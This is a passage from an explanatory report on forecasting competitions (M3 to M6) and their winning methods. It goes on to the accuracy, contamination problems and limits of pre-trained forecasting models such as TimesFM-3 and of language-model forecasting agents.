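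| Method | MASE | Ordinary percentage error | Published sMAPE | Recalculated sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.39 | 17.42 | 13.01 | 12.76 |
| Forecast Pro | 1.47 | 18.00 | 13.19 | 13.06 |
| ForecastX | 1.42 | 17.35 | 13.49 | 13.09 |
| Automatic Box–Jenkins | 1.54 | 19.13 | 14.01 | 13.72 |
| Autobox (three entries) | 1.51–1.69 | 18.23–20.36 | 14.41–15.33 | 13.82–15.46 |
| *After the contest:* | | | | |
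| Automatic ETS | 1.43 | 17.69 | – | 13.07 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.45 | 18.72 | – | 13.57 |
| Average of these two | 1.40 | 17.68 | – | 12.77 |

Theta, which adds half of the fitted trend to a flat forecast, won on sMAPE. The automatic Box–Jenkins forecasts came from Forecast Pro restricted to ARIMA models. According to Hyndman, the full program chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. Restricting it raised the sMAPE from 13.19 to 14.01, a larger difference than the one between the two leading methods. Autobox, which relies on ARIMA models, also trailed, even though its developers could submit three versions and other entrants could normally submit only one.

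Average scores can hide failures to fit a model, which matter to a firm with a thousand products. Free Range Stats' *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015) reports a later test of X-13, the program that many statistical offices use for seasonal adjustment. On its default settings, X-13 failed to fit a model to 412 of the 3,003 series, or 14%. For some, it could not determine how many times to difference the data. For others, it tried to estimate the effect of trading days from a history that was too short. Some M3 series had no usable dates, which X-13 needs to find Easter. The R package's automatic ARIMA function fitted all 3,003.

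X-13's failures are only an inconvenience to a specialist who checks each series, but in an unattended batch, somebody has to decide in advance what the system should do when no model fits. The tester substituted the R function's forecasts in those cases, which made X-13's average score look better than it should have.

The only neural network entered in M3 did relatively poorly. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a follow-up on 111 of the monthly M3 series and received more than 60 algorithms, none of which beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman attributes this to the shortness of the series, none of which had more than 126 observations.

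### M4, where combinations took over

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, of which 95% were yearly, quarterly or monthly. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The six entries based purely on machine learning did badly. None beat the organisers' benchmark combination, and only one beat Naive 2. These are some of the overall scores:

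| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network (winner) | 0.821 |
| FFORMA (second) | 0.838 |
| Card | 0.865 |
| Theta | 0.897 |
| Plain average of three exponential smoothing methods | 0.898 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.903 |
| Exponential smoothing, always with a damped trend | 0.907 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.908 |
| Exponential smoothing, always with a straight-line trend | 0.971 |
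| Exponential smoothing, always without a trend | 0.975 |
| Naive 2 | 1.000 |

The three fixed versions of exponential smoothing repeat the 1982 trend test on a hundred times as many series and add a damped trend. Leaving out the trend gave an sMAPE of 13.1% and a MASE of 1.89. A straight-line trend gave 13.8% and 1.77, so which of these two is better depends on the error measure. A damped trend was more accurate than either on both measures, with 12.7% and 1.68.

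In the M4 competition, the automatic ETS procedure, which decides for each series whether to include a trend, did no better overall than always using a damped trend. The procedure also chooses the seasonal pattern and the error type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trend decision.

### How the winning hybrid worked

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a method that the company describes in Uber's *M4 forecasting competition* as a mixture of hand-coded exponential smoothing formulas and a "black-box" recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads data in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, calls the result hierarchical, because some parameters belong to one series and others are common to many. It works like this:

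1. For each series, smoothing formulas track the level and the seasonal factors. Each series has its own smoothing constants.
2. The program divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, so that a product selling 500 a month and one selling 50,000 look alike to the network.
3. A network trained on many series predicts how the series will move relative to its current level over the whole horizon.
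4. The program multiplies the prediction by the level and the seasonal factors.

If the level is 500, the December factor is 1.37 and the network predicts a rise of 6%, the forecast is 500 × 1.06 × 1.37, or about 726 units. Training adjusts the network and the smoothing constants together.

The network replaces the trend term of ordinary exponential smoothing, so nobody tests whether the planner's sixty months contain a trend. It has learned from thousands of other series how far growth tends to continue after a history like this one. The method's sMAPE was almost 10% lower than the benchmark combination's, which surprised the organisers more than any other result of the contest. The pure machine-learning entries lacked the formulas that handle level and seasonality.

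### Learned weights

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) learns how to weight the forecasts of standard methods. It takes a large collection of series, holds back the end of each, and measures features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. It records each method's error on the held-back values, then trains a machine-learning model to turn the features into weights that minimise the average error of the combined forecast. To forecast a new series, the software measures the same features, gets the weights from the model and combines the methods' forecasts.

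Suppose the software uses the features of the planner's series to give a weight of 50% to a model with drift, 30% to a damped trend and 20% to the naive forecast. If their twelve-month forecasts are 560, 532 and 500, the combined forecast is about 540. The software has included part of the trend instead of having to choose whether to include it.

The M4 entry combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. An earlier system by some of the same researchers used features of each series to pick a single method, and they later switched to weighting several methods.

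### The Card method

Card, an entry in the M4 competition, uses no information from other series. It averages two simple methods, Delta and Rho, which both make conservative forecasts of growth. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) explain in *Card forecasts for M4* that simple ARIMA models are hard to beat but occasionally give wild forecasts, so they concentrated on preventing those.

Delta takes logarithms of the data and estimates growth from past changes. Suppose ten yearly changes were 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 and 30%. The plain average is 6%, mostly because of the last year. Delta also computes the average without the largest change (3.3%), without the three largest (3.0%), and for the latest six years (7.7%). It uses the smallest relevant figure, so it forecasts growth of 3.3% for the first year and 3.0% a year after that. If recent growth and average growth have opposite signs, it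 forecasts no growth. On the US electricity series up to 2013, Delta would have forecast a flat line, because generation had fallen over the latest six years. In 2016 generation was within 0.4% of its 2013 level.

Rho fits a model in which each value depends on the previous one. If the data look close to having a unit root, it imposes one and then shrinks the drift to whichever end of its 90% confidence interval is nearest zero. If the interval includes zero, it sets the drift to zero. In the earlier example with 48 past changes and a typical shock of 10 units, an estimated drift of 3 units a month would shrink to about 0.6, and an estimated drift of 1 would become zero.

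The final step, calibration, treats the averaged forecasts as if they were observations, fits a richer model to the extended series and uses its fitted values as the new forecasts. This mainly improves the seasonal pattern. It hardly changes yearly forecasts but helps a lot with weekly and hourly data. The program forecast all 100,000 series in under half a minute.

### The evidence for averaging

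Paul Newbold and Clive Granger reported in 1974, before the M competitions, that combining forecasts improved accuracy on 106 series. One discussant asked whether a combined method might have the advantages of neither original method. Priestley objected that combining could help only if the Box–Jenkins model was inadequate, since otherwise that model's forecast would be the best possible. Hyndman answers that real data come from processes more complicated than any model, so there is no single correct model.

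When two forecasts have the same typical error σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of the two has a typical error of

σ √((1 + ρ)/2)

If two methods each have an error of 20 units and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts has an error of 19. The benefit disappears only if the two methods always make the same mistakes. In M3, averaging automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA gave an sMAPE of 12.77, about 4% below the mean of their separate scores. The calculation above applies to squared errors rather than sMAPE, but a correlation of 0.84 would give roughly the same gain. Averaging also helped when one program was weaker. Free Range Stats found that the mean of the X-13 and automatic ARIMA forecasts beat both methods on every measure.

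Good weights for combining methods are hard to estimate. In the 1982 contest, a plain average of six methods did better than a version with weights based on the methods' past errors. A single short series contains too little information to estimate the weights accurately, and the estimation errors can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. FFORMA avoids this problem by learning its weights from thousands of series.

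A bad component can also make an average less accurate. Everette Gardner, one of the 1983 commentators, pointed out that the plain average beat its components on percentage error and average rank but not on median error or squared error. Two components that occasionally missed badly had inflated its squared error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, recommend averaging only "non-poisonous" methods, and suggest that averaging a few carefully chosen methods may beat averaging many.

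### M5 and M6

M5, held in 2020, used 42,840 series of unit sales from Walmart, covering individual products in individual stores as well as totals for departments, stores and states. Unlike M4, it included prices and special events that entrants could use as explanatory variables. A student won with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) call this the first clear win for pure machine learning. Experts they interviewed credited the nature of the data and cross-learning, which means training one model on many series. A model can learn far more from thousands of related products sold by one retailer than from a mixed collection of yearly series.

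The strongest benchmark in M5 was an exponential smoothing routine that automatically chose a model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. The winner's error was about 22% lower, but only 415 of 5,507 teams beat the benchmark. Nearly two-thirds of the teams did worse than a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales.

Google tested an automated machine-learning system against these hand-built entries. Its researchers reported in December 2020 that the system ranked 138th of 5,558, in the top 2.5%, after two hours on 500 processors without manual adjustment. Entrants had about four months. This is Google's own account of its product, and the rank does not show how far the system was behind the winner. The result suggests that automated search can outperform almost all hand-built entries in a contest like this, including many by experienced data scientists, but not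 the best ones.

Teams in the M6 competition, which ran live from 2022 to 2023, made monthly forecasts of the relative returns of 100 stocks and funds. Fewer than a quarter of them beat a benchmark that gave every outcome the same probability. Market prices already reflect most of what forecasters know, so these results are of little help to a planner choosing between software and judgement to forecast product sales.

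### What the contests compare

People design the methods entered in M4 and M5, which then run automatically on each series. Andersen spent an hour on each series in 1982. At that rate, M4's 100,000 series would take more than 50 years of full-time work, so entrants put all their effort into the method. If the Card team had spent 500 hours on theirs, that would have been 18 seconds per series.

Doornik and colleagues made many judgements in those hours. They differenced a series unless this raised its variance by more than 20%, a threshold they found by testing on held-back data. They also decided how much history to use and how close to a unit root a series had to be before the program imposed one. They considered but rejected adding a Theta-like forecast to the average, which Castle and colleagues later called a mistake. Adding it after the contest, when the outcomes were public, improved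 the OWA from 0.865 to 0.849. That improvement was about three times the difference between automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA.

The contests therefore show that people can do better by designing and testing one procedure for many series than by modelling each series separately. They don't measure what happens when a firm removes people from forecasting. A firm that installs such a procedure relies on the designers' judgement, which was right on average for the data they used to tune it.

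Luck also affects the rankings. One expert told Alroomi and colleagues that the top three or four methods in M5 were very close, and that different random starting values might have produced another winner. The approach that came fourth in M4 finished 47th in M5, still in the top 1%. Because the winner changes each time, a firm has more reason to trust the features that recur among the top methods, such as damping and averaging, than to copy the latest winner.

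### Do competition series resemble a firm's own?

The organisers of the first M competition filled quotas by type of data rather than sampling at random. Newbold, commenting on the competition, argued that nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, so the usual statistical tests do not apply to the results. M3 and M4 contained no zeros or negative values, so they excluded products like the fish kettle that sell only in some weeks. M5 included slow-selling products, but they all came from one American retailer.

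Testing on more series does not settle which method is most accurate. Castle and colleagues found that accuracy varied about as much from year to year on the 23,000 yearly series in M4 as on the 645 in M3, and that the ranking could change with the choice of test period. On the yearly M3 data, a logarithmic version of Theta had an sMAPE of 16.00, against 16.10 for a simple method that halves average growth. When they dropped the last observation of each series and tested again, the simple method did better, with 15.61 against 15.91 for Theta.

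Methods that learn from the whole collection may have another advantage that a firm using them would not have. The M4 series end at different dates, which the organisers did not reveal. A model trained on series that run through a recession could use them to forecast a series that stops just before it. Castle and colleagues warn that such forecasts can unintentionally use information from the future. Card avoids this problem because it forecasts each series separately, but the winning hybrid and FFORMA learned from many series. Nobody knows how much of their lead, if any, came from this.

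### The error measure and the missing context

Which method wins can depend on the error measure. In M3, Theta had the lowest sMAPE and MASE, while ForecastX had the lowest ordinary percentage error. Newbold objected that the average squared errors in the 1982 contest depended on the units of each series, so multiplying some of the data by 1,000 would have changed the comparison.

Entrants also tune their methods to the score. The Card team submitted 90% prediction intervals to a contest that asked for 95%, because the narrower intervals had scored slightly better on yearly data in their trials. They later found that this did not hold for the other kinds of data.

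Newbold's broader complaint was that the contest did not let forecasters think. Newbold argued that even someone who needs forecasts for many products can first look carefully at a sample of them. Lola Lopes, a psychologist, suggested in reply that programs could do some of this work, such as screening series for outliers and flagging the odd ones for a person. TRAMO and other later programs automated part of this, but people had little to add in M4 because the organisers had removed the names and dates of the series.

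Many forecasters want judgement tested again. In the 2021 survey by Alroomi and colleagues, nine of the 13 experts who answered the question wanted another live contest like M2, and one interviewee asked for a new test of company experts. M6 was live but covered publicly traded assets. M2, with 29 series and five forecasters, is still the only M competition in which entrants could ask a company about its own sales.

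## Can pre-trained forecasting models and language-model agents take over the remaining decisions?

The winning M4 hybrid and FFORMA learned from many series, but their designers still trained them on the collection they had to forecast. A pre-trained forecasting model is trained once on a very large mixture of series, and a firm then applies it to its own products without fitting anything, which removes most of the choices about model structure. Language-model agents keep the familiar models and tests and try to make those choices as an analyst would, using a language model to plan the analysis, run the software and write up the result.

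### How TimesFM-3 forecasts a new series

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 330 million parameters. According to Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, Google trained it on more than a trillion data points, some real and some artificial. The first TimesFM had 100 billion, as Sen and Zhou (2024), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, reported. Given the kitchenware planner's sixty months of sales, the model works as follows:

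1. It rescales the series, much as the M4 hybrid does. If the series has a strong trend, it also removes a straight line.
2. It cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values. Sixty months fill one patch and most of another, and the network ignores the gap.
3. It turns each patch into a token, a list of 1,280 numbers, and passes the tokens through 20 layers. In these layers each token takes in information from earlier ones, a process called attention.
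4. It adds blank placeholders for the future months and fills them all in at once. Earlier versions forecast one patch at a time, so errors could build up.
5. It reverses the rescaling and returns nine quantiles for each month, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The median serves as the point forecast.

The planner supplies the history and the horizon, but no seasonal period, ARIMA orders, trend setting or selection rule. Whether the forecast rises depends on parameters that Google fixed in training, and the planner has no test result or coefficient to explain why it does or doesn't.

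Google's developers still decided when a trend is strong enough to remove in the first step, and they chose the training data from which the network learned how far growth tends to continue. A planner who knows that the product is already in every store that will carry it can't switch off a drift term, because the model has none. The planner would have to change the finished forecast or give the model the number of stores as an explanatory variable.

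TimesFM-3 accepts two kinds of explanatory variable, those known only for the past and those known in advance, such as a promotion calendar. In Jain and Sen's example of ice cream sales, the forecast rises by about 20% on each day with a planned promotion. The planner doesn't have to test whether promotions matter, but still has to think of including them.

The model's quantiles help with stock decisions, but they stop at the 90th percentile. A firm that wants to run out in only one month in twenty needs the 95th.

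### Training-data contamination

Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks. Such rankings are hard to interpret because of contamination, the presence of test data in the training data. For example, the outcomes of the M4 competition have been public since 2018. If a model was trained on them, it may reproduce some of them, and a hold-out test on M4 no longer measures forecasting.

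Leaving out the test series does not fully solve the problem, because a model can still learn about later events from other series that cover the same period, as the M4 methods that learned from many series could.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues on the overlap between training and test data. Of 401 datasets on which researchers had tested 22 pre-trained models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. Developers now qualify their claims accordingly. IBM Research, for instance, claims first place in point forecasting on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard only among replicable models that have no data leakage and forecast new series without further training.

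### A test on data that did not exist before

Ebrahim and colleagues, statisticians at Alexandria University, avoided contamination by generating their own test data. They used nine known processes:

- three ARIMA processes without seasonality, one of them with drift
- a seasonal ARIMA process
- an exponential smoothing process with trend and seasonality
- a level that jumps once
- growth that saturates along an S-shaped curve
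- slow-selling demand with many zeros
- an ARIMA-type process whose volatility changes over time

For each process, the study generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods were given the true seasonal period, which a planner with monthly data would know, while TimesFM-3 was given only the observations.

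The researchers fixed the design and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before producing the first forecast. They kept the protocol in their own archive instead of an external registry, and they defined the worst-case comparison below only after fixing the protocol. None of the hypotheses held without qualification.

For each scenario, a method's ratio is its average MASE divided by the best method's, so the best method has a ratio of 1.

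| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle seasonal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive (repeat the last cycle) | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was the best method in 16 scenarios and automatic ARIMA in 10. In direct comparisons between the two, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 scenarios and worse in 9. Its advantage was that it never did very badly, which matters to a firm with a thousand products and nobody to check the forecasts.

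The average of three classical methods did worse than ARIMA alone, contrary to the usual result in the competitions. One of the three, Theta, assumes a fixed seasonal pattern and failed where the pattern drifted. Castle and colleagues warned against including such bad components in an average.

Pre-trained models do not generally have such a low worst-case ratio. The previous version, TimesFM-2.5, had a worst-case ratio of 2.18, and three rival models had ratios from 2.24 to 3.06, no better than automatic ARIMA. A firm therefore can't assume that replacing one pre-trained model with another is safe.

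The ratios also average over 200 series, so they do not show how often a single product gets a very bad forecast. With randomly drawn parameters for each process, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56.

### Two years of monthly data

The automatic classical routines failed worst on series with 24 observations and a seasonal period of 12. Automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model for these series. Automatic ETS chose one for 8.5% of the seasonal ARIMA series and for none of the series generated by exponential smoothing. On the exponential smoothing series, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for repeating last year's values and 1.15 for TimesFM-3.

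The AICc probably explains much of the ETS result. A model with additive seasonality and no trend has 15 parameters, while the model without seasonality has 3. With 24 observations, the seasonal model's penalty is about 83 points higher, so it would have to cut the sum of squared errors by about 97% to be selected. The required cut falls to 55% with 48 observations and to 44% with the planner's 60. Automatic ARIMA has a similar obstacle, since the R version never takes a seasonal difference when the series has two seasonal cycles or fewer.

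A planner with two years of history can simply repeat last year's figures. Much of the gap in the worst ratios comes from using this seasonal naive forecast as the benchmark. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a rule that tests for seasonality and treats histories this short as non-seasonal. The worst ratio for automatic ARIMA then fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. ARIMA's forecasts in its worst scenario had not improved, but the seasonal naive forecast no longer used the correct period, which made it a weaker benchmark.

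The result reversed with more data. Automatic ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's on seasonal ARIMA data with at least four yearly cycles, and 4–12% lower on the exponential smoothing data. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an explanatory variable raised its error in seven of eight seasonal scenarios. The planner has five cycles of data, so there is little reason to abandon automatic ARIMA if the seasonality is strong.

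### What the right orders and the right package are worth

The study also shows how much accuracy automatic ARIMA loses by having to choose its orders. An "oracle" version, which was given the true orders and only had to estimate the coefficients, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. On the non-seasonal ARIMA series with 24 observations, the automatic version's error was 10–14% higher than the oracle's.

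That is a substantial loss, but the orders are unknown in real data. The oracle gives an upper limit on what an analyst could gain by choosing them well, and the experts who chose orders by hand in the early competitions did not do measurably better than software.

The choice of software package could matter much more. On seasonal ARIMA series with 96 observations, automatic ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in the Python package StatsForecast and 1.04 in the R package forecast, although both follow the same procedure. The Python optimiser set the seasonal smoothing constant near zero, which freezes the seasonal pattern, while the R optimiser set it high. In Nixtla's own benchmark of automatic ARIMA, the Python version did better, so neither package is always the safer choice. A firm could detect a fault like this by running both packages on a sample of its products and looking at the largest differences.

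### Trends that stop and levels that jump

The researchers then extended the horizon to 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. TimesFM-3 still had the smaller worst ratio over the first two years. In the third and fourth years, automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst ratio, 1.41 against 1.80 for TimesFM-3, excluding the saturating series.

The saturating series produced a striking failure. With 200 observations the series had already levelled off at about 200 when the forecast began, and it stayed there. All three of the pre-trained models in this test forecast a decline:

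| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| Automatic ARIMA | – | 2.51 |
| Repeat the last value | – | 1.11 |

A planner using TimesFM-3 to decide on factory capacity would have expected sales to fall by 36%, and Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the model forecast this drop. A drawback of leaving the trend to a pre-trained model is that it has no drift term the analyst could inspect and remove. Comparing long-range forecasts with the recent level would catch this kind of failure.

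TimesFM-3 handled a sudden jump in the level better than the classical methods. After a jump of ten times the typical noise, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained the outcome 97–100% of the time, because the jump had inflated their estimate of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained it 83–89% of the time. A firm that bases its safety stock on these intervals would hold much less stock with TimesFM-3.

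### Slow-selling products

The study's slow-selling series resemble the fish kettle, with a sale in 30% of periods and an average sale of five units. TimesFM-3 beat the best general-purpose classical method by 22–26% on MASE, but forecasting zero every time did better still, with a MASE of 0.67–0.72 against 0.68–0.78 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 scored well because its point forecast is the median, which is close to zero for such a product.

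A firm that needs the expected total can average TimesFM-3's nine quantiles, which gave about the same squared error as the average of past sales. Quantiles taken directly from past sales were slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3's at every series length. Demand in these series did not depend on demand in earlier periods, which favours such simple benchmarks. Promotions or a changing rate of sale might give the model more useful information.

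### Tests on real data

Artificial series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and colleagues also used 1,000 monthly series from M4, scored as in the competition. TimesFM-3 had an OWA of 0.862, level with the entries that had finished fifth to seventh in M4. The four best entries scored 0.831 to 0.849 on this sample, the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA scored 0.868, and automatic ARIMA scored 0.891. TimesFM-3 roughly matched good specialised methods from 2018 without any fitting. M4 may not be a clean test, because although the documented training data for TimesFM-3 exclude the M4 monthly series, nobody outside Google can check the artificial part of those data.

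The researchers also gave each method only the latest part of each history. These are the average MASEs:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Repeat last year | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

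TimesFM-3 and the average of the three classical methods perform almost equally well when the history is as long as the planner's. With two years of data, TimesFM-3's advantage is much smaller here than on the artificial series, probably because many real series have weaker seasonality.

The cleanest real-data test used 101 monthly US macroeconomic series. Every method used the 240 months to December 2024 to forecast January 2025 to June 2026, which is after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by the average of the three classical methods at 0.556. TimesFM-3 scored 0.607, but the difference from the classical methods was not statistically significant.

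A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements much too far, as with the cuts in short-term interest rates during 2024. A person who followed the central bank's announcements might have avoided this familiar mistake of projecting a trend whose cause may soon end. All 101 series cover the same eighteen months of one economy, so the test amounts to far fewer than 101 independent trials.

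Software could choose between TimesFM-3 and ARIMA for each series if it could predict which would be more accurate. Ebrahim and colleagues tried to predict the two methods' relative accuracy on each M4 series from the ten most similar artificial series. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results, so their simulations don't help decide which method to use for which product.

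### Cost and licence

Automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per seasonal series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor with 12 threads. At those speeds, forecasting a thousand products would take about 40 minutes with automatic ARIMA and less than a minute with TimesFM-3. Both would be fast enough for monthly forecasts, but the difference matters for a retailer with millions of daily forecasts.

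Google allows only non-commercial use of the released TimesFM-3 weights, so the kitchenware firm can't use them without a separate agreement. It could use TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2, which have permissive licences, but their worst-case ratios in the simulations were above 2. Jain and Sen announced that TimesFM-3 would become available through BigQuery, Google's commercial data service.

### How agents divide the work

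Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, reviewed 47 papers on language-model agents for time series. They count a system as an agent only if a language model makes at least one decision that changes the course of a multi-step analysis, such as which tool to run next. They note that the studies' test conditions differ too much for a fair overall comparison.

Two systems show how agents can cover most of the analyst's list of decisions:

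| Stage | TimeCopilot | TimeSeriesScientist |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Measures trend, seasonality and stability | A "Curator" repairs gaps and outliers, draws plots and describes the trend and seasonality |
| Model choice | Proposes simple models first and moves to complex ones only if needed | A "Planner" picks candidates from a fixed library |
| Fitting and testing | Compares candidates on held-back data | The Planner tries several settings for each candidate and ranks them by percentage error on held-back data |
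| Final forecast | Uses the best model | A "Forecaster" uses the best model, a weighted average or a combination less sensitive to outliers |
| Reporting | Explains its choices and answers questions | A "Reporter" writes up the forecasts, reasons and limitations |

TimeCopilot can call on ten pre-trained models as well as automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta. The main difference from the AutoML systems described earlier is that the language model chooses what to try and explains why in ordinary language, so a planner can read why the system included a trend. The explanation can be plausible even when the choice is wrong. TimeSeriesScientist also ranks models by a percentage error that favours forecasts that are too low.

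### What gains their developers measured

In *TimeCopilot*, Garza and Rosillo (2025) report the best overall performance on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, for about $24 of computing. They got this result by taking the median of the forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, another pre-trained model. This is good evidence for combining pre-trained models, but a firm can take a median without an agent, and the result is not evidence that the language model chooses models well.

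Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TimeSeriesScientist* that their agent's error was on average 10.4% lower than that of statistical methods and 38.2% lower than that of language models asked directly for a forecast. The language models were a weak baseline. GPT-4o, for example, had average percentage errors of 184%, 265% and 260% on three of the eight datasets, while forecasting zero at every step gives an error of exactly 100%. Among the statistical methods, linear regression matched or slightly beat the agent at short horizons.

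Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the preprocessing stage raised the average error by 41.8%, more than removing the diagnosis or the tuning of settings did. This fits the large effect of preprocessing in the benchmarks described earlier, but the experiment does not show whether a fixed cleaning rule would have done as well as the language model.

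*Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents* (Yeh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that chooses training data, using 8,600 traffic sensors in California. To forecast one sensor, a language model read descriptions of nearby and similar sensors, proposed which ones to train on, and revised its proposals after seeing the errors on held-back data. Across four small forecasting models, the system lowered the error by about 6% on average compared with training on all the sensors. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the agent's choices, because the system also removed the most unusual data and gave each model a second round of training. The paper also does not compare the agent with a simple rule, such as using the ten most similar sensors.

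### What independent tests found

The two general-purpose agents did much worse when other researchers tested them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CastWorld*, compared 23 existing forecasting methods and their own agent on 1,310 tasks from 25 datasets, covering eight fields. These are some of the average MASEs:

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| CastWorld's own agent | 0.828 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.896 |
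| Chronos, with no agent | 0.991 |
| TimeCopilot | 1.289 |
| TimeSeriesScientist | 1.422 |
| ARIMA with explanatory variables | 1.713 |

Only four of the 14 existing systems based on language models beat the pre-trained model Chronos used on its own. A firm would have done better on these tasks with Chronos alone than with TimeCopilot or TimeSeriesScientist.

CastWorld's own agent had several advantages. It could look up events, domain knowledge, similar past cases and variables such as the weather, and start from the forecasts of four pre-trained models. Some tasks also assumed perfect forecasts of the outside variables, which no real forecaster has.

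With the same language model in this environment, the toolkits of TimeCopilot and TimeSeriesScientist scored about 62 out of 100 for forecast quality, against 63 for CastWorld's toolkit. This suggests that the information and the starting forecasts matter more than how the agent organises its tools.

### Can agents use information that is not in the series?

An agent might be most useful for adjusting a forecast to account for something absent from the sales history, the decision that automatic methods handle worst. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) is about this step between a baseline forecast and one that a business can use.

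Early tests were discouraging. Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalBench*, built 2,775 tasks from 191 series. Some multiple-choice questions concerned only the history, such as the direction of the trend or whether there was seasonality. Others required the system to relate the series to a written description of its circumstances. The table shows the share of correct answers, with GPT-4o as the language model in both cases:

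| Questions | System | Retail | Energy | Laboratory system | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | GPT-4o alone | 64% | 68% | 13% | 47% |
| History only | TimeSeriesScientist | 34% | 28% | 29% | 10% |
| With context | GPT-4o alone | 3% | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| With context | TimeSeriesScientist | 3% | 22% | 22% | 29% |

The agent described the history worse than the language model alone did in three of the four fields, although this is the main job of its Curator. Descriptions of upcoming events did not consistently improve the answers. The retail scores of 3% are so low that the benchmark's automatic scoring rules may be partly responsible. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

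Newer language models still forecast poorly from numbers alone. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were less accurate than every pre-trained forecasting model when given only the history. At medium and long horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol was 5–7% worse than repeating the last seasonal cycle. Adding structured information about future effects cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's by 29.6%, making both at least as accurate as the pre-trained models. Given the same information, a system that could also use tools beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6% at short horizons and 22.9% at long ones.

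These gains are close to an upper limit. Pan and colleagues describe the benchmark's information as verified future effects, but a planner can only estimate what a promotion will do. The four-company study showed how inaccurate such estimates can be.

In one CastWorld example, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash made a good adjustment to a forecast of requests to New York's 311 city service line. It had 28 days of data and had to forecast the next week. It started from an average of several models, but this did not match recent demand, so it looked up the calendar and the weather. It found a clear difference between weekdays and weekends but only a weak link with rain, so it rebuilt the weekly pattern and left rain out. The revision lowered the MASE by 9.6%.

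Agents rarely work this thoroughly. Pan and colleagues ran 15 language models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 250 tasks each. After making a first forecast, 12 of the 15 looked for more information in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. On a shared set of 48 tasks, GPT-6 Astra revised its forecast in 19 and submitted a revision worse than its first forecast in 4 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised its forecast in 9 and submitted a worse one in 3.

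### Agents and human analysts

The TimeSeriesScientist, TemporalBench and CastWorld papers compare their systems with other programs, not with human forecasters. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) found that letting a language model write and run code improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about time series, and that simple arithmetic accounted for many of the correct answers. The paper acknowledges that such questions cannot show whether an agent could replace an analyst. A better test would require the agent to build an analysis from scratch with noisy, incomplete data.

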